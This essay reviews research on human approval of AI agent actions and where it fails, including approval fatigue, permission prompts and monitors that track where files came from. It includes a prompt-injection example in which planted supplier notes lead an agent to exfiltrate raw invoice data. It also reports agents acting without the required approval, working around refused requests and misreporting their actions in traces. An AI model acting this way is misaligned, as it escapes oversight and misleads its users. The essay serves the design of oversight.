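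Approving an action is also harder in some ways than checking finished work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, contrast it with code review, where a developer can look at the changes for as long as they like and come back to them later. Someone approving a command mid-task has to predict its effects. Those effects may never appear in the code, for example if the command reads a password file.

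Approving every action also takes time. At ten seconds each, 200 prompts would take 33 minutes. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a practitioner who felt that approvals defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour was of interest. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

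Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, or 13.6%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so low a figure, since a 95% confidence interval runs from about 11.6% to 15.8%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers in this table follow from those:

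| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the check together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely half a percentage point more than the check alone. If people are no more attentive than these testers were, requiring them to approve every action adds very little to an automated check, though it still takes up their time.

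Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which people take less care as they answer more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. People who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

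Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, even if it caused the whole decline. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, when they had answered few prompts. Reducing the number of prompts enough to prevent fatigue would not solve that problem.

The test environment may have made people more careless than they would be at work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of Anthropic's testers may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing on the machine was worth protecting. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

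The testers' refusal rate for harmless commands is unknown, but Claude Code's ordinary users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were roughly 4.5 times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so at least some of them were reading the prompts. Most still approved the dangerous command, and the test environment would have to have lowered the 13.6% refusal rate by a great deal for the rate in ordinary use to be reassuring.

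### Why an approval rate proves little

Anthropic's other evidence comes from real use. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 actions are dangerous and that nobody refuses a harmless one:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions refused | Approval rate |
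|---|---|---|
| Catches every dangerous action | 10 | 99.0% |
| Catches 13.6% of them | 1.36 on average | About 99.9% |
| Allows everything unread | 0 | 100% |

The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and someone who reads nothing differ by only one percentage point, and all three reviewers approve more than 97% of actions. A lower rate wouldn't show careful review either. Someone who refused 3% of actions at random would approve 97% and, on average, stop 0.3 of the 10 dangerous ones. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 30 of the 1,000 actions were dangerous.

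The approval rate depends on three quantities:

approval rate = 1 − *b* × *r* − (1 − *b*) × *f*

Here *b* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *r* is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer refuses, and *f* is the share of harmless actions they refuse. Only *r* and *f* describe the reviewer, and neither can be calculated from one number. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93% for Claude Code. The figure may have risen to 97% because users became less careful, or because the agent proposed fewer actions they objected to.

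Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate for individual actions with how users treat plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are clearly able to say no. But this difference could arise without any difference in care, because a plan bundles many decisions and gives the user more to object to. Someone who objected to 3% of individual actions, and rejected any plan containing one of them, would reject about 39% of plans with 16 steps (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Users may also reject a plan because they want a revised version, which is a normal part of planning.

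*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists better evidence that human approval works, including how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and how good their decisions are in a sample of cases. The paper also recommends testing whether reviewers notice errors by planting flawed proposals that are blocked from taking effect. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind, so its 13.6% is better evidence than the 97%.

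The paper argues that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. In the meeting example, a user who clicks "allow" eight times without reading has nominally approved each action but has really only started the task.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 to see whether approval prevents harm in practice. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

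At a severity of 7 or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real projects, where mistakes have real consequences. But it is much harder to interpret, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions. If Anthropic flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 63 would contain serious unrequested harm. If it flagged 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because it flagged milder problems there, 72 would. Auto mode would then have the lower percentage but slightly more sessions with serious unrequested harm.

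Users also chose their mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. People who work on live systems may have kept manual approval because a mistake would do serious damage, and their sessions would then contain more severe harm because of the work itself, regardless of the mode. Even with manual approval, users didn't always see each action, because many had already allowed whole classes of commands.

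A user might not ask the agent to delete some database rows but knowingly agree when it proposes to. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the grader counted such a deletion as unrequested. If it did, it would have counted some informed decisions as failures of manual approval.

Anthropic also had a stake in the answer, because it published these results to justify a change to its own product. Before publication, its staff told the software developer Simon Willison that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The staff may have had good internal data by then, but outside researchers would need the commands, the numbers of flagged sessions and the grading instructions to check the conclusion. The controlled experiment is the better of the two pieces of evidence because it doesn't depend on who chose which mode.

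### Pilots who had to consent

Decades earlier, aviation researchers studied a similar arrangement called "management by consent", in which automation may take an action only after the pilot agrees to it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to air traffic control instructions (clearances).

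Each scenario contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance's goals couldn't all be met. In others, the clearance was sound, but the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so didn't stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the automation was at fault, and were most likely to miss the problem when it did more than they expected.

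An agent's user is in much the same position. The request corresponds to the clearance, and overreach corresponds to automation that does more than expected. A user who remembers asking the agent to "tell everyone" will probably approve a prompt to send a message, because the task involves sending messages, but the extra recipients are easier to miss.

These pilots were trained professionals, and eight scenarios are too few to cause the fatigue that might set in after hundreds of prompts. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next. Someone who doesn't know what to expect has nothing to compare a proposal with. This could also help explain why so many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command early in the session, though Anthropic didn't ask them what they had expected.

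More suspicion wouldn't necessarily have helped. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) linked poor detection to high trust in air traffic control, as one might expect, but also to low trust in the automation. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation had used it less, and so knew less about what it normally did.

### Habits from other dialogs

People also bring habits learned elsewhere to an agent's first approval prompt. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. They used response times and visits to the help page to separate considered answers from automatic ones. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Polite wording and button labels that stressed the choice was voluntary both made people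 less likely to consent.

They attribute this to years of licence agreements, which had trained people to click "accept" on anything similar. This is plausible but remains an inference, because the experiment varied the dialog and not people's past exposure to licences. If they are right, users would already have some prompt fatigue before an agent first asks for approval.

Felt and colleagues found comparable habits among Android users in 2011. Android then listed an app's permissions just before installation, and users could accept all of them or cancel. Of 308 people who answered an online survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers then watched people install a coupon app on their own phones. Of 24 people, 4 looked at the permissions, 10 didn't look but knew about them, and 10 didn't know the page listed any.

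Three of the 10 people who knew about the permissions volunteered that they used to read them but had stopped. About 90% of apps triggered permission warnings at the time, so reading them rarely helped anyone tell a bad app from a good one. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location until she saw how many did.

Users can learn the same lesson from agent prompts. If 1 in 100 prompts concerns a dangerous action, a user who answers 50 prompts has about a 61% chance of never seeing one (0.99⁵⁰). For that user, "allow" has always been the right answer. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was concerned about permissions at first, but noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring".

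Understanding was low too, with only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answering all three questions about what permissions meant. Agent prompts have an advantage here because they appear when the agent is about to do something specific, while Android's list appeared before the user had opened the app. But agent prompts also appear far more often. Android's designers had asked at installation because they feared that frequent prompts would teach people to press "OK" every time, though people dismissed the installation page anyway.

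### What developers say they do

Recent surveys suggest that careless approval is common even among people who are careful elsewhere. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

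Developers who knew of problems with agents were also more likely to skip close review. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

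People who approve loosely may run into more incidents, so a survey taken at one point in time can't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. Some people who approve loosely may also rely on watching the agent as it works and stopping it. But developers who gave agents more freedom showed no sign of making up for it with other safeguards. They approved more actions without close review, so scrutiny was often weakest where the agent had the most to decide.

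In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work planned to test the result and ship it without reading anything.

All of these figures are self-reports, and people tend to overstate their caution. In Felt and colleagues' online survey, 56.7% said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked for details in person, only 5 of 25 people could describe such a case. The actual share of developers who read agent prompts carefully could therefore be well below 47.7%. However, skipping a prompt can be reasonable, for example when it is the tenth request to run the same harmless test.

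### When approval is worth keeping

A prompt can still be useful before a serious and irreversible step. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive. Approving that request without reading it might have been disastrous, and refusing it had almost no downside.

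That interviewee prefers to carry out justified deletions by hand. This fits the earlier calculation, in which users who approve nearly everything do better when the agent leaves the dangerous step to them than when it asks for approval. Deleting by hand also makes the user type or select what will disappear, which is harder to do without looking.

Approval also works better with fewer prompts. Felt and colleagues recommended removing warnings about permissions with no clear risk, because they teach people that warnings in general don't matter. The meeting agent would then ask for approval only for the changed event and the four messages.

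The best result for per-action approval comes from Yan's experiment, where people who approved each of 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the overreach, over four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Several differences between the tests could explain this gap. Yan's participants only had to supervise the agent, while Anthropic's testers also had coding to do. Seven of the 18 actions Yan's participants saw were unwanted, which was often enough for them to learn that "allow" could be wrong. Real users are usually in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers, but a company could bring someone closer to the conditions in Yan's experiment by making review their main task for a while, for example during a major software release.

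Some people are better at this. Felt and colleagues found that 5 of their 25 interviewees both knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. Anthropic's 13.6% could mean that nearly everyone catches an occasional dangerous command, or that a small group catches most of them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell which. If there is such a group, its members have good reason to keep per-action approval. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permissions and prefer to be asked each time. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets.

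However, careful users of AI agents can't protect other users by warning them. Felt and colleagues hoped that a knowledgeable minority of Android users would warn others through app reviews, which was possible because everyone installed the same app. An agent's request to delete a particular folder usually appears to one person, once, so nobody else has seen it before and could warn them.

Even a careful refusal may stop only the action in the prompt. In another experience from Salerno and colleagues' interviews, a user was debugging with OpenAI's Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. After the user refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and tried another approach, and the user couldn't tell whether that approach was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between refusing one action, such as reading a password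 file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password. Without that choice, a user who stops the meeting agent from emailing the department may next see a request to post the date in the department's chat, and will have to catch the same mistake again.

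## What an approval prompt shows and omits

Anthropic's testers could have caught the dangerous command by reading the prompt, because the danger was visible in its text. In other cases, the fact that makes an action wrong appears outside the prompt, so a user can't judge the action however carefully they read the prompt.

Some prompts leave out details of the action itself. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that many agent programs ask for permission tool by tool. Someone who permanently allows a file-reading tool so that the agent can look at source code has also allowed the agent to read passwords.

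In other cases the user sees no prompt at all. *How Agents Ask for Permission* tested five commercial agents in mid-2026, including the Claude chatbot. With its "Needs approval" setting on, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. They therefore couldn't rely on Claude to prompt them before every action that needed approval.

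Developers notice these gaps. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed understood their agents mainly through what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and were much less sure what happened out of view. One developer surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it".

### Summary totals only

The steps that came before the prompt are the hardest omission to fix. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. An attacker has planted instructions in one supplier's note. After reading the note, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to email the file to the auditor.

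| What the user might check | What they would find | Visible in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Email, which the user permits | Yes |
| Recipient | The auditor, whom the user approved | Yes |
| File name | report.csv, which looks ordinary | Yes |
| Contents of the file | Raw rows, which the user ruled out | No |

Hossain and colleagues distinguish local from cumulative violations. A local violation, such as an email to a recipient the user has excluded, is evident from the proposed action and its details. A cumulative violation is evident only when someone considers the action alongside earlier steps. The email to the auditor is cumulative because every part of it looks acceptable until the user learns how the agent made the file.

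The same thing could happen with the meeting. Suppose the user says that guests mustn't see any private appointments. The agent exports the whole week, including a medical appointment, to a file called availability.pdf, and later asks to attach the file to a message to the four guests. This could happen without an attacker if the agent included the full week to be helpful.

Software can detect such cases if it records where each file came from. In the system that Hossain and colleagues built, a new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to make it:

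history(new file) ⊇ history(input 1) ∪ … ∪ history(input *k*)

The symbol ⊇ means that the new file's history contains at least everything on the right. Renaming or compressing report.csv would therefore not hide its origin. But a file of acceptable totals also comes from the raw rows, so the system must also check what the agent did with them. It then classifies the proposed action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete.

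### Four versions of the same prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested how much such evidence helps by asking 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules, for a total of 960 decisions. Twenty people used each of four interfaces. The simplest showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a full chronological log of earlier steps.

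The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the result of the action. It quoted the restriction, then stated in one place that the email's attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so reviewers had to compare the statement with the restriction themselves. They could also open the log entries that the statement was based on.

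| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Across the four interfaces, reviewers got better at telling unsafe requests from benign ones, not just more suspicious, though they also refused more legitimate work. Their blocking and completion rates sum to 1.37, 1.47, 1.55 and 1.62, compared with 1 for someone who refuses at random.

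Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it reduced unsafe approvals by a further 8.3 percentage points, or 7.9 after adjusting for differences such as task length. The 95% credible interval for this last estimate runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so organising the same information may not have improved approval decisions.

The log's benefit is also hard to isolate because the interface that added it also displayed the user's restriction, which the first two interfaces did not. A real user would have written "summary totals only" and might well remember it an hour later, so part of the improvement may come from a reminder that some users don't need.

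Reviewers still approved some violations when they had more information. People with the full log approved 10 of 40 local violations, which took no investigation to identify, and people with the organised version approved 7 of 40. For cumulative violations, the figures were 29 of 80 and 22 of 80. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed for such chains and suggest showing the derivation step by step. These groups are small, so comparisons between them are only rough.

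### When the explanation is wrong

The volunteers always saw correct statements about consequences. In real use, the monitoring software has to work these out, and it makes mistakes. In a separate test with 120 violations, it identified 107, missed 7 and classed 6 as unknown. It recognised about 86% of cumulative violations with a full record of the agent's steps, but only 64% when part of the record was missing. Someone who trusts a confidently worded but wrong statement could do worse than someone who reads the log, and Hossain and colleagues say this should be tested next.

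With the monitor in place, a person may not need to decide at all. In simulated runs with two small language models, letting every request through led to forbidden actions in 110 of 240 attacks. When the software blocked everything it classed as a violation or unknown, the number fell to 13. The agents completed slightly fewer legitimate runs, 206 of 240 instead of 214. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving clear cases to the software and sending people the unknown ones, with a note of what evidence is missing. That division seems sensible, although it gives people the cases for which they have the least evidence.

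### Traces that reassure

Many agents already provide fuller evidence in a trace, a record of their steps and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its actions alongside screenshots.

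In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Often the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only half of the affected participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering food, read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the basket when it had added two.

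The second study compared three types of summary of a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People spotted wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between the types of summary, which may account for some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable.

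This mistake is easy to make because a summary of the agent's steps can leave out an error in how it carried out one of them. "Found the meeting, checked Friday, notified attendees" describes a reasonable process whether the agent wrote to four people or to the whole department.

For the third study, the researchers attached a checklist of requirements and assumptions to the full trace, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged eight finished tasks, half with this interface and half with a version of the ordinary one. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which measures a difference in units of standard deviation and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

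| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

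People found errors 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but their judgements were barely more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the wrong answer was right. The study had so few participants that all of these estimates are uncertain, and only the interval for misplaced confidence excludes zero, narrowly. If these effects are real, though, finding some errors sooner would not make up for the added confidence in wrong answers.

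The green check marks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a check mark beside that requirement. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by recording the agent's tool calls and ignoring its description of them. An approval prompt shouldn't rely on the agent's description either, since an agent that has misunderstood "everyone" will also say that its messages are going to everyone.

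### Checking the wrong thing

Even people who look for evidence may not find the right piece. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent on short programming tasks. Pattie Maes, who defended interface agents in 1997, was one of the researchers. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions.

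In one task, an agent wrote a program to add up a customer's charges, but the program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the mistake, nor would testing a cancelled charge. To find it, a user had to read the code closely enough to spot it, or test a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

| How far people got | Tasks with a hidden defect |
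|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28 of 71. Inattention explains few of the remaining failures, because people skipped extra checks in only six tasks. Far more often, they failed because their checks could not have exposed the defect. In five tasks, they misread evidence that was on the screen.

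In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The six beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that fuller prompts will help most when the user already understands the subject. An accountant who reads that report.csv contains raw rows knows what that implies, but someone who doesn't know databases may learn nothing from seeing a database command in full.

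### Seeing only the agent's path

An agent's choices also affect what its user looks at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) studied people overseeing an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes or false claims that a product is nearly sold out. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal.

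Overseers avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 designs, equally often on four and less often on two. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements, which matches its figures only if the four ties are included.) With pre-ticked boxes, 80% of overseers avoided the manipulation, compared with 33% of people working alone. On pages that falsely implied that visitors had to register, overseers did worse, at 25% compared with 40%. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

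The improvement came partly from caution. Many overseers stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't noticed. Stopping was never a mistake in the study because every website was manipulative, so the figures don't measure how often these overseers would have stopped an agent on an honest site.

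Overseers saw less of the page. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one admitted, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest item. Eight said they switched between a panel showing the agent's plan and one showing its actions, and often missed something while switching.

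Tang and colleagues also tested Operator without an overseer. It avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five, which included the pre-ticked boxes and the registration page. Human overseers later did worst on the same five, with avoidance rates of 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25%. People working alone also found these designs hard, so the agent was right to ask. But asking protects only users who can see what the difficulty is. Tang and colleagues recommend that a confirmation request list what the agent inspected, which options it considered and any manipulative features it found, because without this information people give "blind approvals".

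### What an informed decision costs

All this evidence takes time to read. At the median times in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a session of 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes with the short description, 55 minutes with the organised version and 64 minutes with the plain log. Real totals would probably be higher, since a few very long decisions raise the total but not the median. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people spent longer on tasks in which they caught the hidden defect (10.8 minutes) than on those in which they missed it (5.8 minutes).

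Whether the extra 28 minutes are worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. The table below applies the experiment's approval rates to 100 requests and compares the organised version with the short description.

| Unsafe requests among 100 | Extra unsafe actions stopped | Extra benign actions refused | Extra minutes per extra unsafe action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.4 | 2.9 | 2 |
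| 10 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 91 |

If one request in 100 is unsafe, the user spends about an hour and a half and refuses about 19 benign requests for each additional unsafe action they stop. That is far too much to prevent a misplaced calendar entry, but it may be worthwhile to prevent an agent from sending a client's invoices to an outsider, which nobody can undo. The true burden is probably greater, because people who rarely see an unsafe request are unlikely to stay as alert as these volunteers.

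An agent could save the user time by showing fuller, organised prompts for fewer actions. Suppose the user has 27 minutes, enough for 100 short prompts or about 49 organised ones, and any action without a prompt goes ahead. If 10 of the 100 actions are unsafe, short prompts would stop 4.5 of them on average. Organised prompts would stop about three-quarters of the unsafe actions they covered, so they would do better only if the chosen half included at least six of the 10. A random half would include five on average, so organised prompts would then stop fewer unsafe actions than short prompts for everything.

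Deciding which requests need a full prompt is easier for local violations than for cumulative ones. A designer could reserve full prompts for unfamiliar recipients, deletions and payments, which would probably catch most local violations. But this filter would miss an email to an approved auditor with an ordinary attachment. To flag that email, the software would have to check where report.csv came from.

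## Deciding in advance with plans and standing rules

If an informed decision takes half a minute, few people will make a hundred in one session. Designers can reduce the number of decisions by having users decide earlier. With plan approval, the user accepts or edits a list of intended steps before the agent begins. With standing rules, the user sets a permission for a class of actions, usually "allow", "ask" or "never", and a program applies it whenever such an action comes up.

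### What the user has to foresee

Suppose the meeting agent proposes a plan to find Thursday's meeting, check when the guests are free, move the meeting to Friday and message the guests. If the plan names the meeting and the four guests, the user can correct a mistake about either before the agent acts. But the user can't plan around problems the agent has yet to discover, such as the usual room being taken on Friday.

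A user setting a standing rule has less information to decide with, because the rule covers tasks that nobody has thought of yet. "Always allow messages" would let through an email to the whole department. "Never" would make the job impossible, and "ask" would bring the prompts back. A narrower rule that allows messages to an event's guests and requires approval for messages to anyone else would work well here, but the user has to think of it beforehand.

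For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them at one company. The limits these developers set on agents depended on which failures they had imagined or already experienced. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default mode and had "not messed around with the configurations too much".

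### One day under three designs

Yan's experiment is the most direct test of whether standing rules protect people. All 113 participants followed the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. They all saw the same descriptions of its 18 actions, which included required actions such as "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35" and seven overreach actions such as "Read your recent bank transactions."

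One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed eight that it judged to fit the task and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

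| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on decisions, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the required work, and their ratings of control didn't differ reliably.

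The rules also saved little time. They cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with per-action approval, but total time by only about 13 seconds, with a plausible range from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow over a longer period because people set up the rules only once.

Yan first assigned people at random, but this left few usable participants with standing rules, so Yan recruited more people for that group only. Because these later recruits might have differed from the others, Yan repeated the analysis with just the 94 usable participants from the random phase, of whom only 16 had set rules. In that analysis, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), so the later recruitment does not seem to explain the result.

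In the automated review, the model flagged every overreach action, but participants then approved 46% of them. If the program had blocked all ten actions the model was unsure about, it would have stopped all the overreach but also 3 of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport.

### Why standing rules stopped less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 chose "ask" for all four categories. Most of the overreach therefore came back to them as prompts:

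| Rule | Overreach actions covered | Carried out | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 (90%) at a prompt. "Allow" rules let through very few.

The rule-setters approved a surprisingly high 66.8% of the overreach actions they saw, while the group asked to approve each action approved 40.3% of the same actions. If the rule-setters had refused prompts as often as that group did, their refusals and "never" rules together would have blocked about 61% of overreach actions, slightly more than per-action approval did.

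Part of the difference in approval rates comes from who saw the prompts. Ten people chose "never" for private information, so only less cautious participants had to decide whether the agent could read their messages. But this can't explain the lower blocking rate, which includes those ten people's automatic refusals. Participants may have seen a prompt triggered by their own rule as a sign that the safeguard was working, but this is a guess, because Yan didn't ask them for their reasons.

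People also didn't reliably stick to what they had said earlier. Before the task, they were asked whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. In 56 cases, someone answered "never" about a kind of overreach, set "ask" as the rule and later saw a matching prompt. They approved 24 of the 56 prompts. They may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details, but their earlier answer didn't protect them.

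A "never" rule would have protected them, but such rules could also block required actions. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions and 11 required ones. The exception was private information, where every action that day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing required. Still, 23 people chose "ask". Their choice is understandable, since they didn't know in advance which actions would come up, and on another day they might have wanted the agent to look up an address in their messages.

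Yan concludes that "ask" leaves the decision unmade, so it isn't a neutral compromise between the other two options. That seems right, and it suggests that the prompts could instead help people set rules. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the software could propose a rule for that colleague alone and keep asking about new recipients. Yan also suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover before they choose it.

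### Why Yan's participants blocked more than Anthropic's testers

People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while Anthropic's paid coding testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Both groups clicked "allow" or "deny" at a prompt, but other differences between the tests probably explain most of the gap.

Yan's prompts used plain language, such as "Read your private messages", that needed no interpretation. Participants had to open a separate panel to see the tool's technical name. A coding tester, by contrast, has to work out what a typed command will do.

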